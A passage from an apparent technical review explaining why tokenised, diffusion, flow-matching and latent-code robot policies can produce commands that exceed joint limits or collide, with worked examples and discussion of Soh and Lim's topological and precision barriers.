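where k runs from 1 to H − 1. Every coefficient appears in every command. Take 16 joint offsets with the ±0.06 rad range from before. If the integer for c₀ is 10 too high, all 16 steps are 0.015 rad too large, and the joint ends 0.24 rad from where it should be. If instead the integer for c₁ is 10 too high, the early steps are too large and the late ones too small by the same amount. The joint ends in the right place but is 0.11 rad off halfway through. A joint that should have stayed at 2.80 rad would reach 2.91 rad and come back, and a check of the final posture alone would miss the violation.

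FAST also loses the guarantee that decoded commands stay within the normalised range. The published decoder, *processing_action_tokenizer.py*, does not clip its output. A 16-step chunk that stays between −1 and 1 can have a scaled c₀ of 40, and another can have a scaled c₁ of 36. Decoding both values in one chunk, with the other coefficients at zero, produces a first command of 2.27. Software around the decoder can clip this command, and some newer tokenizers do so themselves. *ReAT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps every decoded command within the normalised range.

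Some token sequences do not decode at all. A FAST token expands into a variable number of coefficients, and the total must match the chunk size exactly. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees a match in sequences the policy generates. When the count is wrong, the published decoder sets all coefficients to zero. If the actions are offsets with a symmetric range, the arm then stays still, which *ActionCodec2* (2026) describes as a stationary rest action. But if they are absolute joint targets, zero is the midpoint between the two percentiles, which may be far from the arm's current position.

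### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so over many steps it will also draw improbable ones.

If the forbidden bins together hold 1% of the probability, sampling picks one of them about once in 100 steps. Greedy decoding avoids them as long as some permitted bin is more probable than any forbidden one, which stops the leak described in the previous section. Developers who sample can lower the rate with a temperature below 1, which sharpens the distribution. With only two bins, one permitted and one forbidden, a temperature of 0.7 reduces 1% to 0.14%.

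Greedy decoding is worse than sampling when the most probable bin is forbidden. With joint 1 at 2.85 rad, suppose the model assigns 40% probability to a step of +0.05 rad, which would break the limit, 35% to no movement and 25% to −0.02 rad. Greedy decoding breaks the limit every time, while sampling breaks it in 40% of cases.

In practice, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling depends on task performance. Pertsch and colleagues decode greedily on most tasks but sample at a temperature of 0.7 on two-armed robots. Some of their recordings begin with the robot hovering in its starting position, and sampling helped the policy move away from it. Zhan and colleagues sample from the ten most probable tokens at a temperature of 1, which excludes less probable tokens but still allows a forbidden token to be chosen if it is among the ten.

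### Could the decoder mask forbidden tokens?

During a robot task, RT-2 masks every token that doesn't stand for a bin, so the model cannot output a word. This guarantees a well-formed command. To enforce a joint limit, the mask would also have to exclude a different set of bins at every step.

For binned joint offsets, this is feasible. At 2.85 rad, joint 1 has 0.0473 rad left, so the decoder can set the probability of every larger step to zero and rescale the rest. It needs

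- the measured joint angle, and the joint's speed if it is to leave room for braking
- the percentiles that convert bins to radians
- the limits of this particular arm
- the sum of the offsets already chosen in the chunk.

The measurement must also be recent. Pertsch and colleagues report that π0-FAST, the VLA they trained with FAST tokens, takes about 750 ms to generate a chunk. If the arm keeps moving during that time, a joint turning at 0.75 rad/s covers 0.56 rad.

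A collision margin is much harder to enforce by masking tokens, because clearance depends on all the joints together. When the decoder chooses the token for joint 1, it has not yet chosen the others. It should exclude a token only if no choice for the remaining joints would keep the arm clear. With 255 bins and seven joints, there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations for a single step, and testing each one requires a model of the arm and the position of every obstacle. If the model outputs gripper commands instead of joint commands, the decoder would also need the joint angles from the inverse kinematics solver for each candidate.

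This kind of lookahead works when the rule concerns only the symbols. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies it to household plans made of words. It expresses the rule as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan from left to right, and gives zero probability to any token that would leave no valid way to complete the plan. The finished plan is therefore certain to obey the rule. Unlike an arm's state after each movement, the automaton's state after each token is known exactly.

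Masking FAST tokens one at a time does not work well, because a later coefficient can push the curve over a limit or pull it back. The decoder would have to complete a chunk, decode it and test every step. OAT and ReAT allow earlier tests, since any prefix of their token sequence decodes to a full chunk. But later tokens revise that chunk, so only a test of the final version is conclusive.

Researchers have built decoders of this type. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes a 2025 method by Kapoor and colleagues that masks or down-weights tokens according to rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "stay 5 cm away until the task ends". According to the review, the guarantee depends on the quality of the encoded rule and the system model. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) presents a method that changes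 a frozen model's action distribution only as much as needed to reach a required level of compliance with such rules.

A mask that checks only the next step can also lead the robot into a dead end, where every remaining command is legal but the policy can no longer finish the task safely. Nguyen and colleagues address this with a decoder that, when an alarm triggers, re-ranks a few candidate actions by their likelihood, their predicted safety and an estimate of the options they leave open. In six simulated settings, it lowered the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy. It reduced violations but did not rule them out. If the alarm does not trigger, the robot executes the original action even if it leads to a dead end.

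### Token models in 2026

Researchers now use OpenVLA and π0-FAST mostly as baselines. On LIBERO, Fan and colleagues found violations in about 23% of OpenVLA's episodes, and π0-FAST had the worst severity score of the 18 policies they tested. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) uses OpenVLA's bins but fills in the tokens of a chunk in parallel instead of from left to right.

Most newer token models learn their tokenizer from data. OAT compresses a chunk into eight tokens, ordered from the coarse shape of the motion to its details. In ReAT, each token corrects the error left by the earlier ones. *FASTer* (2025) generates its tokens in blocks and adds an action expert, a part of the network dedicated to actions. *SA-VLA* (2026) uses the robot's state to guide the tokenizer, but to improve generalisation, not to enforce limits. According to *ActionCodec2*, G0.5, the autoregressive model from August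 2026, also uses a learned action-token prior.

OAT and ReAT train their tokenizers to reconstruct recorded chunks, so this stage doesn't account for joint limits either. Researchers choose between tokenizers mainly by task success. On ten long LIBERO tasks, Zhan and colleagues measured success rates of 71.2% for ReAT and 61.5% for OAT, both with eight tokens, compared with 21.0% for FAST and 12.1% for plain bins.

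Other current models, including π0.7, use tokens only inside the network. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* uses OAT's compact codes to feed the unfinished action back into the vision-language backbone while a continuous generator refines it. OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT, replaced the tokens with a head that outputs numbers directly, according to the review *Physical AI* (2026). These models do not choose the final command from a list of tokens, so there is no token to mask and no built-in range.

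## Why do diffusion and flow models generate forbidden actions?

Diffusion and flow-matching heads turn random noise into a chunk of continuous commands. If a scene allows two separate groups of safe actions and the model can generate actions from both, it will also generate some of the forbidden actions in between. Soh and Lim prove this for any head whose output varies continuously with its noise. The proof alone doesn't establish how often this happens, which depends on how abruptly the output switches from one group to the other. Many trained models avoid the problem because they have stopped generating actions from one of the groups.

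### From noise to an action chunk

Diffusion heads learn from the mixtures of a demonstrated chunk a⁰ and noise ε described earlier:

aᵏ = √ᾱₖ a⁰ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε.

Many heads learn to predict the noise in this mixture rather than the clean chunk, with the loss ‖ε − ε_θ(aᵏ, k, o)‖². *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion policies of this kind. Either prediction can be converted into the other.

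At run time the head starts from pure noise and repeats two operations, which *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) gives for DDIM, a common sampler:

â⁰ = (aᵏ − √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε_θ)/√ᾱₖ
aᵏ⁻¹ = √ᾱₖ₋₁ â⁰ + √(1 − ᾱₖ₋₁) ε_θ.

The first line estimates the clean chunk. The second puts a smaller amount of noise back, and the loop continues until none is left.

Flow matching uses a straight line from noise to action. With z as the noise and t running from 0 to 1, the mixture is a_t = t a + (1 − t) z, and the network v_θ learns the direction of the line by minimising ‖v_θ(a_t, t, o) − (a − z)‖². To generate a chunk in K steps, the sampler repeatedly computes

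a_{t+1/K} = a_t + v_θ(a_t, t, o)/K.

Diffusion policies often need 5 to 100 network evaluations per action (*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some VLAs, such as RDT, use diffusion, while others, such as π0, use flow matching (*Beyond Noise Steering*, 2026).

Neither the diffusion nor the flow sampling loop checks joint limits or clearances. A 16-step chunk for seven joints consists of 112 numbers. If the demonstrated range is −1 to 1, about 36 of them start outside it, because a standard Gaussian puts 32% of its probability there. These starting values do no harm, since the robot executes only the final chunk. But the intermediate chunks can take any values, including ones that would put the robot inside an obstacle, and the last step does not guarantee that the final chunk avoids it.

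Once the network is trained, the whole sampling loop amounts to a single function, which *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) writes as a = G_θ(s, z). For a given state s, the action a depends only on the noise z. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and Soh and Lim include all of it in z.

### Two ways round a post

Suppose a gripper has to get past a post. Half of the demonstrators steer it 10 cm to the left of the post's centre, and half steer it 10 cm to the right. The gripper collides with the post if it passes within 5 cm of the centre. In units of 10 cm, the demonstrated actions are −1 and +1, and actions between −0.5 and +0.5 are forbidden.

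For this dataset the ideal flow-matching network can be written down exactly. When the sampler has reached the value x at time t, the average of the demonstrated actions that could have led there is

m(x, t) = tanh(t x/(1 − t)²),

and the direction with the smallest squared error is (m − x)/(1 − t).

At t = 0 the network's input is only noise, so its best prediction is the average of left and right. A one-step sampler therefore returns 0 whatever the starting noise z, and the gripper drives into the post. *MARS Policy* (2026) makes the general point that the learned direction averages over the alternatives, and that the random start lets the model produce more than one of them. With two steps the output is tanh(z), which is forbidden whenever z lies between −0.55 and 0.55. This happens in 42% of draws.

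More steps help a great deal:

| Steps | Steepest change in output per unit of noise | Forbidden samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 cm | 42% |
| 4 | 1.1 m | 4.0% |
| 10 | 446 m | 0.010% |

All three samplers use the same perfect network and unlimited data. They differ only in how sharply the output switches from left to right as z crosses zero. At ten steps the switch is very sharp, but about one draw in 10,000 still lands in between.

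### The topological barrier

Soh and Lim write the probability of an action hallucination (an action outside the safe action set) in state s as

H(s) = Pr[ f(s, π(s, z)) = 0 ],

where π(s, z) is the action that the head produces from noise z, and f is the test for legality introduced earlier.

Their first result, which they call the topological barrier, explains why H(s) stays above zero in the example. Some noise vectors lead to a pass on the left and others to a pass on the right. Because the head is continuous, moving gradually from a noise vector of the first kind to one of the second changes the action without a jump. The two groups of safe actions do not touch, so somewhere on the way the action must leave both and become forbidden. Noise vectors close to that point also produce forbidden actions, and Gaussian noise has a positive probability of falling there. Soh and Lim call the set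 of noise vectors that produce forbidden actions a seam.

More data, a larger network or better perception does not remove the seam. The proof already assumes that the head receives the true state of the robot and its surroundings. Clipping the output doesn't help either, because a continuous function is still continuous after clipping.

Theorem 11 puts a number on the seam. Suppose there are M separate safe groups at least 2W apart, and that every action within W of a group but outside it is forbidden. Suppose also that the output changes by at most L per unit of noise, for all noise vectors up to length R. Then

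H(s) ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ ] − q(R).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, pᵢ is the probability that the noise is shorter than R and leads to group i, and q(R) is the probability that the noise is longer than R.

The proof uses the limit L on how fast the output can change as the noise changes. Two noise vectors that lead to different groups must be at least 2W/L apart, so each group's region of noise has a border of width W/L that leads to forbidden actions, and these borders do not overlap. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the minimum probability of such a border.

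For two equally likely groups, leaving out the tail term q(R), the theorem reduces to

H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1.

This minimum is 8.0% at W/L = 0.1 and 0.80% at W/L = 0.01. For the post, W is 5 cm, so a head whose output changes by at most 50 cm per unit of noise produces at least 8% forbidden samples. To get below 0.01%, the output must change by about 400 m per unit of noise somewhere along the seam. For the three samplers in the table, the formula gives minimums of 38%, 3.6% and 0.009%, which are close to the true rates.

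The minimum rises with the number of groups. At W/L = 0.1, it is 13% for four equally likely groups. It is lower when the groups are not equally likely. At the same W/L, it drops from 8% for an even left-right split to 3.5% if the policy passes on the right only 10% of the time, and to 0.5% if it does so only 1% of the time.

The tail term q(R) can be large enough that the theorem guarantees nothing. With two-dimensional noise and R = 3, q(R) is 1.1%, which is more than the 0.80% in the second example. A larger R fixes this, but the bound on steepness then has to hold over a larger region. R must be larger still for a noise vector of 112 numbers, which typically has a length of about 10.6.

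### Can a network be steep enough?

The demand for steepness is older than VLAs. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, considered two equally likely Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart. A function that turns standard Gaussian noise into exactly this distribution must have

L ≥ σ exp(D²/(8σ²)).

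With σ = 1 cm, L must be at least 23 cm per unit of noise when the centres are 5 cm apart, and at least 2.7 km per unit of noise when they are 10 cm apart.

However, Salmona and colleagues also found in experiments that diffusion models seem to reproduce separate clusters correctly with a network that is not especially steep. The table shows how this is possible. In the ten-step sampler, no single step stretches distances by more than a factor of 90, but together the steps stretch them by about 4,500. L in Soh and Lim's theorem refers to the whole sampler, so a small constant for the network does not contradict the theorem. But because L can be large, the guaranteed share of forbidden samples can be tiny.

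Trained models still produce some forbidden actions. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes a diffusion model trained on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million samples it generated fell between neighbouring clusters, where the training distribution has practically no probability. Their number depended mainly on the amount of training data, the width and spacing of the clusters, and the number of sampling steps.

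### The precision barrier

Contact tasks have a different problem, which exists even if the safe actions form a single group. To insert a peg, the robot must keep it within a small tolerance δ of the hole's axis. The ideal actions form a set with k dimensions, fewer than the d dimensions of the action space, and the difference d − k is called the codimension. Two sideways coordinates of the peg have to be right, so the codimension is 2.

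Soh and Lim show that for small δ the success probability S satisfies

S ≤ C δ^(d−k) p_max,

where p_max is the highest probability density that the policy reaches within the tolerance, and C depends only on the shape of the ideal set. With codimension 2, halving the tolerance quarters the attainable success, unless the density rises fourfold.

Suppose the peg's sideways errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 mm in each direction. The policy then succeeds in 11.8% of attempts at a tolerance of 0.5 mm, and in 3.1% at 0.25 mm. To succeed in 99% of attempts at 0.5 mm, it must reduce the standard deviation to 0.16 mm, which requires a peak probability density about 37 times the original.

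A sampler can produce such a density by collapse, which means squeezing a large region of noise into a small region of actions. It can also fold, so that many separate regions of noise lead to the same actions. If it does neither enough, it misses the tolerance. Soh and Lim call this a trilemma: collapse, fold or hallucinate. In symbols, a policy that keeps its hallucination rate below η must satisfy

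N κ^(−d) ≥ (1 − η) δ^(−(d−k))/(C ρ_max).

N is the largest number of noise vectors that lead to the same action, κ is the smallest factor by which the sampler scales distances near the ideal set, and ρ_max is the peak density of the noise. An exactly computed flow is reversible, so it can't fold two noise vectors onto the same action (N = 1). It can reach a tight tolerance only by collapsing distances near the ideal set, which makes κ small.

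Diffusion and flow models use many steps partly because shrinking distances a thousandfold in one step requires an extreme function, while ten steps can do it by halving the distances each time. If each step halves the sideways error, a tolerance ten times finer takes only three or four more steps.

Collapse also limits methods that improve the policy by searching over its noise. If nearly all noise vectors lead to almost the same action, the search has few distinct actions to choose from.

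A miss in this analysis is not always a safety violation. A gripper that closes 2 mm too low may hit the table, but one that closes 2 mm too high may just fail to pick up the object. Soh and Lim count both as hallucinations because their definition treats every action outside the tolerance as unsafe.

### What the synthetic experiments measured

Soh and Lim tested the topological barrier by training small flow-matching and diffusion models on two-dimensional actions. The safe actions formed horizontal strips separated by forbidden gaps, and the training data covered every strip equally. For each setting and random seed, they generated a million samples and counted those outside the strips. They also estimated L by moving the noise slightly at 2,048 points and measuring how much the output changed.

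The share of forbidden samples rose roughly in proportion to the number of strips, and it rose with W/L, as the theorem predicts. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the seam from blurring at the strips' hard edges. Any smooth density spills a little over a hard edge, even with only one strip. More strips mean more edges, so a model that only blurred each edge would also produce a higher share of forbidden samples as strips were added. The count also includes samples that fell outside the outer border of the whole band of strips, where there is no second group to cross to.

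The precision experiment imitated grasping a mug from the side. Each action had seven numbers for position and orientation, and the ideal grasps varied only in height and in the angle around the mug. The set of ideal grasps therefore had codimension 5, so halving the tolerance would cut the attainable success by a factor of 32 if the density stayed the same. Tighter tolerances raised the hallucination rate sharply. With more sampling steps, the models shrank distances less at each step, which spread out the collapse as the theory suggests.

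### Do real robot policies have a seam?

A much larger study, *Much Ado About Noising* by Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), suggests that on common benchmarks they mostly do not. It compared flow-matching policies with regression policies, which output a single action and use no noise. The comparison covered 28 benchmarks and used the same network architectures for both. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision.

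Pan and colleagues also looked for separate groups of actions where they seemed most likely to occur. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose, and from some positions it can go round either side equally well. Every trajectory they sampled from such a position went to the same side. In another test, they executed the average of 64 samples. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, the average would have gone through the middle and failed. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task.

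In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) agree with Soh and Lim that a sampler can cover separate groups of actions only if its output changes sharply with small changes in the noise, or if it also generates actions between the groups. But they found few scenes with several distinct demonstrated actions in standard simulation benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive.

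If a policy generates only one group of actions, its noise has no boundary between samples that lead to different groups. The topological barrier is therefore unlikely to explain most of the violations that Fan and colleagues counted on LIBERO, one of the benchmarks in Pan and colleagues' comparison.

The study offers more support for the many-steps explanation, but less than Soh and Lim claim. Pan and colleagues attributed flow matching's advantage to the combination of noise during training and several computation steps, each with its own training target. A policy with two steps and no noise at run time matched full flow matching with nine steps. On ten long LIBERO tasks, it succeeded in 82.2% of trials, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for the better of two regression policies. In a Push-T illustration, a flow model drove straight into the block when it used few steps and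 went around the side when it used more.

The precision barrier cannot be the reason a regression policy does worse on precise tasks, although Soh and Lim write that their theory explains these findings. A regression policy has already collapsed completely and has no spread, so the barrier does not limit its success. Pan and colleagues say that no known mechanism accounts for the difference. They measured task success and closeness to the demonstrators' actions, not collisions or joint-limit violations.

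### How policies lose a group

Pan and colleagues suspect that the data are too sparse because demonstrators rarely took two conflicting actions in nearly the same situation. Zhang and colleagues show that a policy can lose a group of actions even when the data are perfectly balanced. They trained ten diffusion policies on Push-T from a symmetric start and paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies each went the same way in all 50 of their runs. The preferred direction varied between policies.

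Diffusion itself does not force this outcome. Zhang and colleagues also built an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrated chunks, as in the post example, and with the same sampler its samples went each way about equally often. When they moved the noisy input from one group towards the other, the ideal denoiser's predicted action moved by 4.29 units and the trained networks' by only 0.24. The trained networks' predictions changed far too little with the input to separate the groups, and small imbalances in training then pushed nearly every sample to one side.

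The remedy changes only how training pairs noise with actions. It matches each action chunk in a batch with a nearby noise vector instead of a random one, so different groups start from different regions of noise. This raised the response to 1.93 and, in three simulated tasks, increased the share of the rarer group by a factor of 6.0 to 14.6. When a policy recovers the second group, the seam also returns, although steeper transitions keep it thin.

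### When the barrier does not apply

The theorem applies only when safe actions fall into separate groups, which joint limits alone do not create. When commands set target angles, the permitted angles form a box, and a sampler can reach every part of it without leaving it. Clipping the targets is then enough to keep them within the position limits. Separate groups arise from obstacles, or from inverse kinematics, where two postures may fit the same gripper pose with no permitted posture in between.

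Whether safe actions form separate groups also depends on how long an action is. A gripper 30 cm in front of the post can move 2 cm in any direction without touching it, so its safe steps form a single group. A chunk of 16 such steps covers 32 cm, so the chunk that goes straight ahead is forbidden, and the chunks that go left and right form separate groups. Soh and Lim acknowledge that single steps are often free of the barrier, but add that a small step between two routes can be legal and still lead into a dead end. Robots that execute only the start of each chunk can correct their course before they reach the post if they settle on a side in time.

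The continuity assumption is hard to dispute for standard heads, because their networks and sampling steps are continuous. The smoothness assumption is weaker, because a sampler that switches abruptly enough can make the forbidden share negligible. The 8% figure uses an example value, W/L = 0.1, without a measurement of L for a full-size VLA, and the ratio could be much smaller on a particular robot. If a policy reaches both groups, the theorem establishes that it generates forbidden actions at a rate above zero, but finding the actual rate requires measurement.

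### Dropping a group or choosing it first

A policy that always passes on the left has no boundary between left and right actions. This is sensible for many tasks, since the robot only needs one way to succeed. But if something blocks the left side, Zhang and colleagues point out that the policy may fail even though its training data contained a feasible alternative. Datres and colleagues make the same point about inverse kinematics, where keeping one family of postures discards others that an obstacle or a joint limit may later require. Run-time methods that steer the sampler away from collisions also need these alternatives. *CAPE* (2025) notes that strong steering pushes samples away from anything the model has learned, while weak steering fails to prevent the collision.

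Dropping a group in each scene doesn't remove every seam either. Suppose a policy passes on the left when the post is slightly to the right, and on the right when the post is slightly to the left. If the network is also continuous in its observations, its output must pass through the middle for some post position in between. This is the same argument as before, with the scene in place of the noise, and it also applies to regression policies.

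The other solution is to make the choice discrete. A planner first picks "left" or "right", and a continuous head then generates a chunk for that side only. Because the planner has no options between "left" and "right", no noise vector has to lead to an action in between. Soh and Lim cite two such systems. VFP has separate expert networks for different groups, and Hybrid Diffusion Planner generates discrete plan symbols alongside the motion. Both performed better than comparable models without the discrete part, a result Soh and Lim call suggestive support.

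The planner must switch abruptly from one expert to another. If the model averages its experts' outputs with smoothly varying weights, the whole system is continuous again, and some outputs will fall between passing the post on the left and passing it on the right. The planner also has to keep to its decision, because a robot that goes left for one action chunk and right for the next can still end up at the post.

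A discrete choice moves the risk to the planner, which may pick the blocked side. Developers may also have to specify the groups in advance or label them in the data, which Zhang and colleagues note is difficult when the alternatives are numerous or unknown. Even after a correct choice, the continuous head must generate actions that keep enough distance from the post on the chosen side, and the discrete choice does not help with that.

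## Why can a blend of two safe motions be unsafe?

Suppose one demonstrator steers the gripper 8 cm to the left of the centre of an obstacle with a 5 cm radius, and another steers it 8 cm to the right. If the gripper is a point, both paths have 3 cm of clearance, but their average goes straight through the obstacle's centre. A weighted average also hits the obstacle unless one path has less than about 19% of the weight.

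Blends can arise when a regression model fits conflicting demonstrations, when a model mixes internal codes, or when run-time software averages overlapping action chunks. Averaging the joint angles of two safe motions cannot break a joint position limit, so the blend can pass a joint-limit check and still hit something.

### Joint limits survive averaging, but clearance does not

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The box of permitted joint angles is convex. If the postures q^A and q^B are both within the limits, then for any weight w between 0 and 1 and for every joint

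q_min ≤ (1 − w) q^A + w q^B ≤ q_max.

For joint 1 of the Panda, 2.80 and 2.88 rad average to 2.84 rad, which is below the limit of 2.8973 rad. The blend also stays within velocity and acceleration limits if the weight w is constant during the motion. If w changes, the joint must also move from one plan toward the other. When the plans are 1 rad apart and w shifts fully from one to the other in 0.2 s, this adds 5 rad/s, which is more than any Panda joint allows.

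Collision-free postures do not form a convex set, so a blend of two of them can collide. The two-joint arm with 0.4 m links can reach the point (0.4, 0.4) with joint angles of either 0° and 90° or 90° and −90°. The average, 45° and 0°, is a straight arm whose gripper is 23 cm beyond the target. A blend with 70% of the first posture and 30% of the second turns the inner link to 27°, where it hits the post from the earlier example. Datres and colleagues note that averaging inverse kinematics solutions can produce a joint command that matches none of them.

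Blending gripper positions can also break joint limits, because the joint angles are a nonlinear function of the gripper's position. Suppose the same arm has an elbow that bends no further than 150°. The elbow bends by 141° when the gripper is 10 cm in front of the base and 25 cm to the left, and by the same amount at the mirror-image position on the right. Halfway between these positions, the gripper would be only 10 cm from the base, which would require a bend of 166°. The elbow limit creates a region around the base that the gripper can't reach, and the midpoint lies inside it.

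Orientations cause a similar problem. Angles of 170° and −170° are only 20° apart, but their numerical average is 0°, which points the gripper the opposite way.

### The latent code in ACT

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) is a well-known model that commands joint angles directly. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced it for a pair of low-cost arms in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. They also collected the demonstrations in joint space, partly because standard inverse kinematics often failed near singularities. ACT is still in use, and Hugging Face's *ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers)* says it is the first model the LeRobot library's developers recommend to beginners.

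ACT is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. During training, an encoder reads a demonstrated chunk and the current joint positions, and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 32 numbers. A random sample from these Gaussians is the latent code z. Zhao and colleagues call it a style variable, because they want it to capture how one demonstration differs from another. A decoder then receives z, the camera images and the joint positions, and reconstructs the chunk. The loss is

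L = (1/N) Σᵢ |aᵢ − âᵢ| + β Σ_d KL( q(z_d | a, o) ‖ N(0, 1) ).

The first term is the reconstruction error over the N = 1,400 numbers in a chunk (14 targets for each of 100 steps). The second penalises departures of the encoder's output from a standard Gaussian, which limits how much information z can carry. When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated chunk to encode, so ACT drops the encoder and sets z to 0.

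ACT always uses the code z = 0 at run time, so it does not mix codes. But it can still output a blend of motions if the decoder learned to produce one for that code.

Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, measured how much the code contributes. The original training command sets β to 10, so each nat of information adds 10 to the loss, while the reconstruction error is about 0.09. Recording an even choice between left and right takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which would add 6.9 to the loss, far more than better reconstruction could remove. On ACT's two simulated tasks, Kang found no latent dimension in use at this setting. Zhao and colleagues reported that success on human demonstrations fell from 35.3% to 2% without the encoder, but Kang could not reproduce the drop. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, the encoder raised success by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence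 interval from −7.0 to 13.6.

A decoder that ignores its code is a regression model. With an absolute-error loss, it learns the median of each number separately, and Kang points out that these medians can form a sequence nobody demonstrated. Suppose one person passes the obstacle 8 cm to the left, another passes it 8 cm to the right, and a third lifts the gripper 15 cm to go over it. The sideways positions are −8, 8 and 0 cm, and the lifts are 0, 0 and 15 cm. Both medians are 0, so the model drives the gripper straight into the obstacle.

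If the code carries information, z = 0 may not match any demonstration. Kang tested this with scripted demonstrations in which a coin flip decided whether one arm handed a cube to the other at a high or low position. Without the KL penalty, a classifier could identify the choice from the encoder's output every time. Replacing the sampled code with zero then raised the reconstruction error 3.6-fold early in the episode. This error measures distance from the demonstrated motion, and Kang did not count collisions.

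### What happens between two codes

The training loss scores the decoder only at codes that the encoder produced for recorded chunks. Suppose the code is −1 for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right. One decoder that fits both demonstrations perfectly is

sideways position = 8z cm, lift = 0.

Another is

sideways position = 8z cm, lift = 15(1 − z²) cm.

At z = 0, the first decoder drives the gripper into the 8 cm tall obstacle, while the second lifts the gripper 15 cm and clears it. Both decoders have zero reconstruction error, so the loss does not favor the safe one.

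The box argument fails here too, because decoding the average of two codes need not give the average of their actions. Suppose a decoder sets joint 1 of the Panda to 2.80 + 0.15(1 − z²) rad. The codes z = −1 and z = +1 both decode to 2.80 rad, but their average, z = 0, decodes to 2.95 rad, which is past the joint's limit.

The encoder's random sampling spreads each recorded chunk over a small region of codes, so training can fill some of the gap. But if the regions for left and right overlap, the decoder has to reproduce both motions from the same code, and a squared-error loss favours their average. When no safe motion connects the two groups, Soh and Lim's topological barrier guarantees that some code between them decodes to a forbidden action.

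### Latent actions learned from video

Latent action models learn action codes from video instead of recorded commands. *villa-X* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent action as an abstract representation of the motion between two frames. An encoder compares the frames and outputs a code, often from a fixed codebook, and a decoder predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. LAPA (2024), an early example, trains a vision-language model to predict such codes, then fine-tunes it on robot commands. *GO-1* encodes the difference between frames 30 apart and uses a diffusion head to produce the commands (*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025).

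Developers can train a latent action model on videos of people, which contain no robot joint angles. The objective used to learn its action codes does not include the robot's limits. *UniVLA* (2025) describes the decoder of its latent action model as essentially a world model that predicts future observations. Thorpe and colleagues warn that codes learned for prediction need not correspond to physical variables, and that plans built from them can look plausible but be infeasible.

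*DexLatentWorld* (2026) combined codes on purpose. Averaging the codes for a forward and a rightward hand motion produced a predicted path between the two, and alternating them produced a composed motion. This is useful if the robot needs to move diagonally. But if a glass stands on the diagonal, the averaged motion leads into it, even when the paths ahead and to the right are both clear.

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) applies interpolation inside π0. The researchers average the model's internal features for a task into a vector they call a text latent. To combine two tasks, they inject a mixture of their text latents, shifting the weight linearly from the first to the second as the robot works. This raised π0's success rate to as much as 83%, even though the training data did not contain the combined motions. The mixture is furthest from both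 known tasks in the middle of the run, and the success rate does not measure whether the arm hit something at that point.

Training can also cover new combinations directly. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) pairs an observation with a skill that did not appear with it in the demonstrations, and takes the action target from a demonstrated execution. The new combination then has a training target, unlike a point between two codes.

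### Averaging overlapping chunks

Many robots average finished commands rather than codes. ACT can predict a new 100-step chunk at every control step, which gives up to 100 predictions for the same moment. Temporal ensembling executes their weighted average,

a_t = Σᵢ wᵢ aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−m i),

where i = 0 is the oldest prediction. At m = 0.01, the largest of 100 weights is only 2.7 times the smallest, so old plans retain a lot of influence.

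Averaging chunks is harmless when they follow the same route at the same pace and differ only by small errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) treats later commands in a chunk as the output of a delayed policy, which acts on an older observation. Averaging several predictions then works like averaging an ensemble of models. For example, averaging eight predictions with independent errors of 4 mm reduces the error to about 1.4 mm. If every prediction passes the obstacle on the left, the average does too.

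Averaging chunks becomes dangerous when the model switches from one safe path to another. Suppose the earlier chunks pass the obstacle 8 cm to the left, and every new chunk passes it 8 cm to the right. With equal weights, the average moves 0.16 cm to the right at each step. It stays within 5 cm of the centre line for 63 steps, or about 1.3 seconds at ACT's 50 commands per second. A gripper that reaches the obstacle during that time hits it.

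Blending two plans for the same route can also cause a collision if their timing differs. Say the gripper has to rise 10 cm and then move sideways over a box that is 8 cm tall and starts 2 cm to the side. At the same moment, one chunk puts the gripper 4 cm up, before it has moved sideways, and another puts it 10 cm up and 6 cm across. Both positions are clear of the box, but their average is 7 cm up and 3 cm across, which is inside it.

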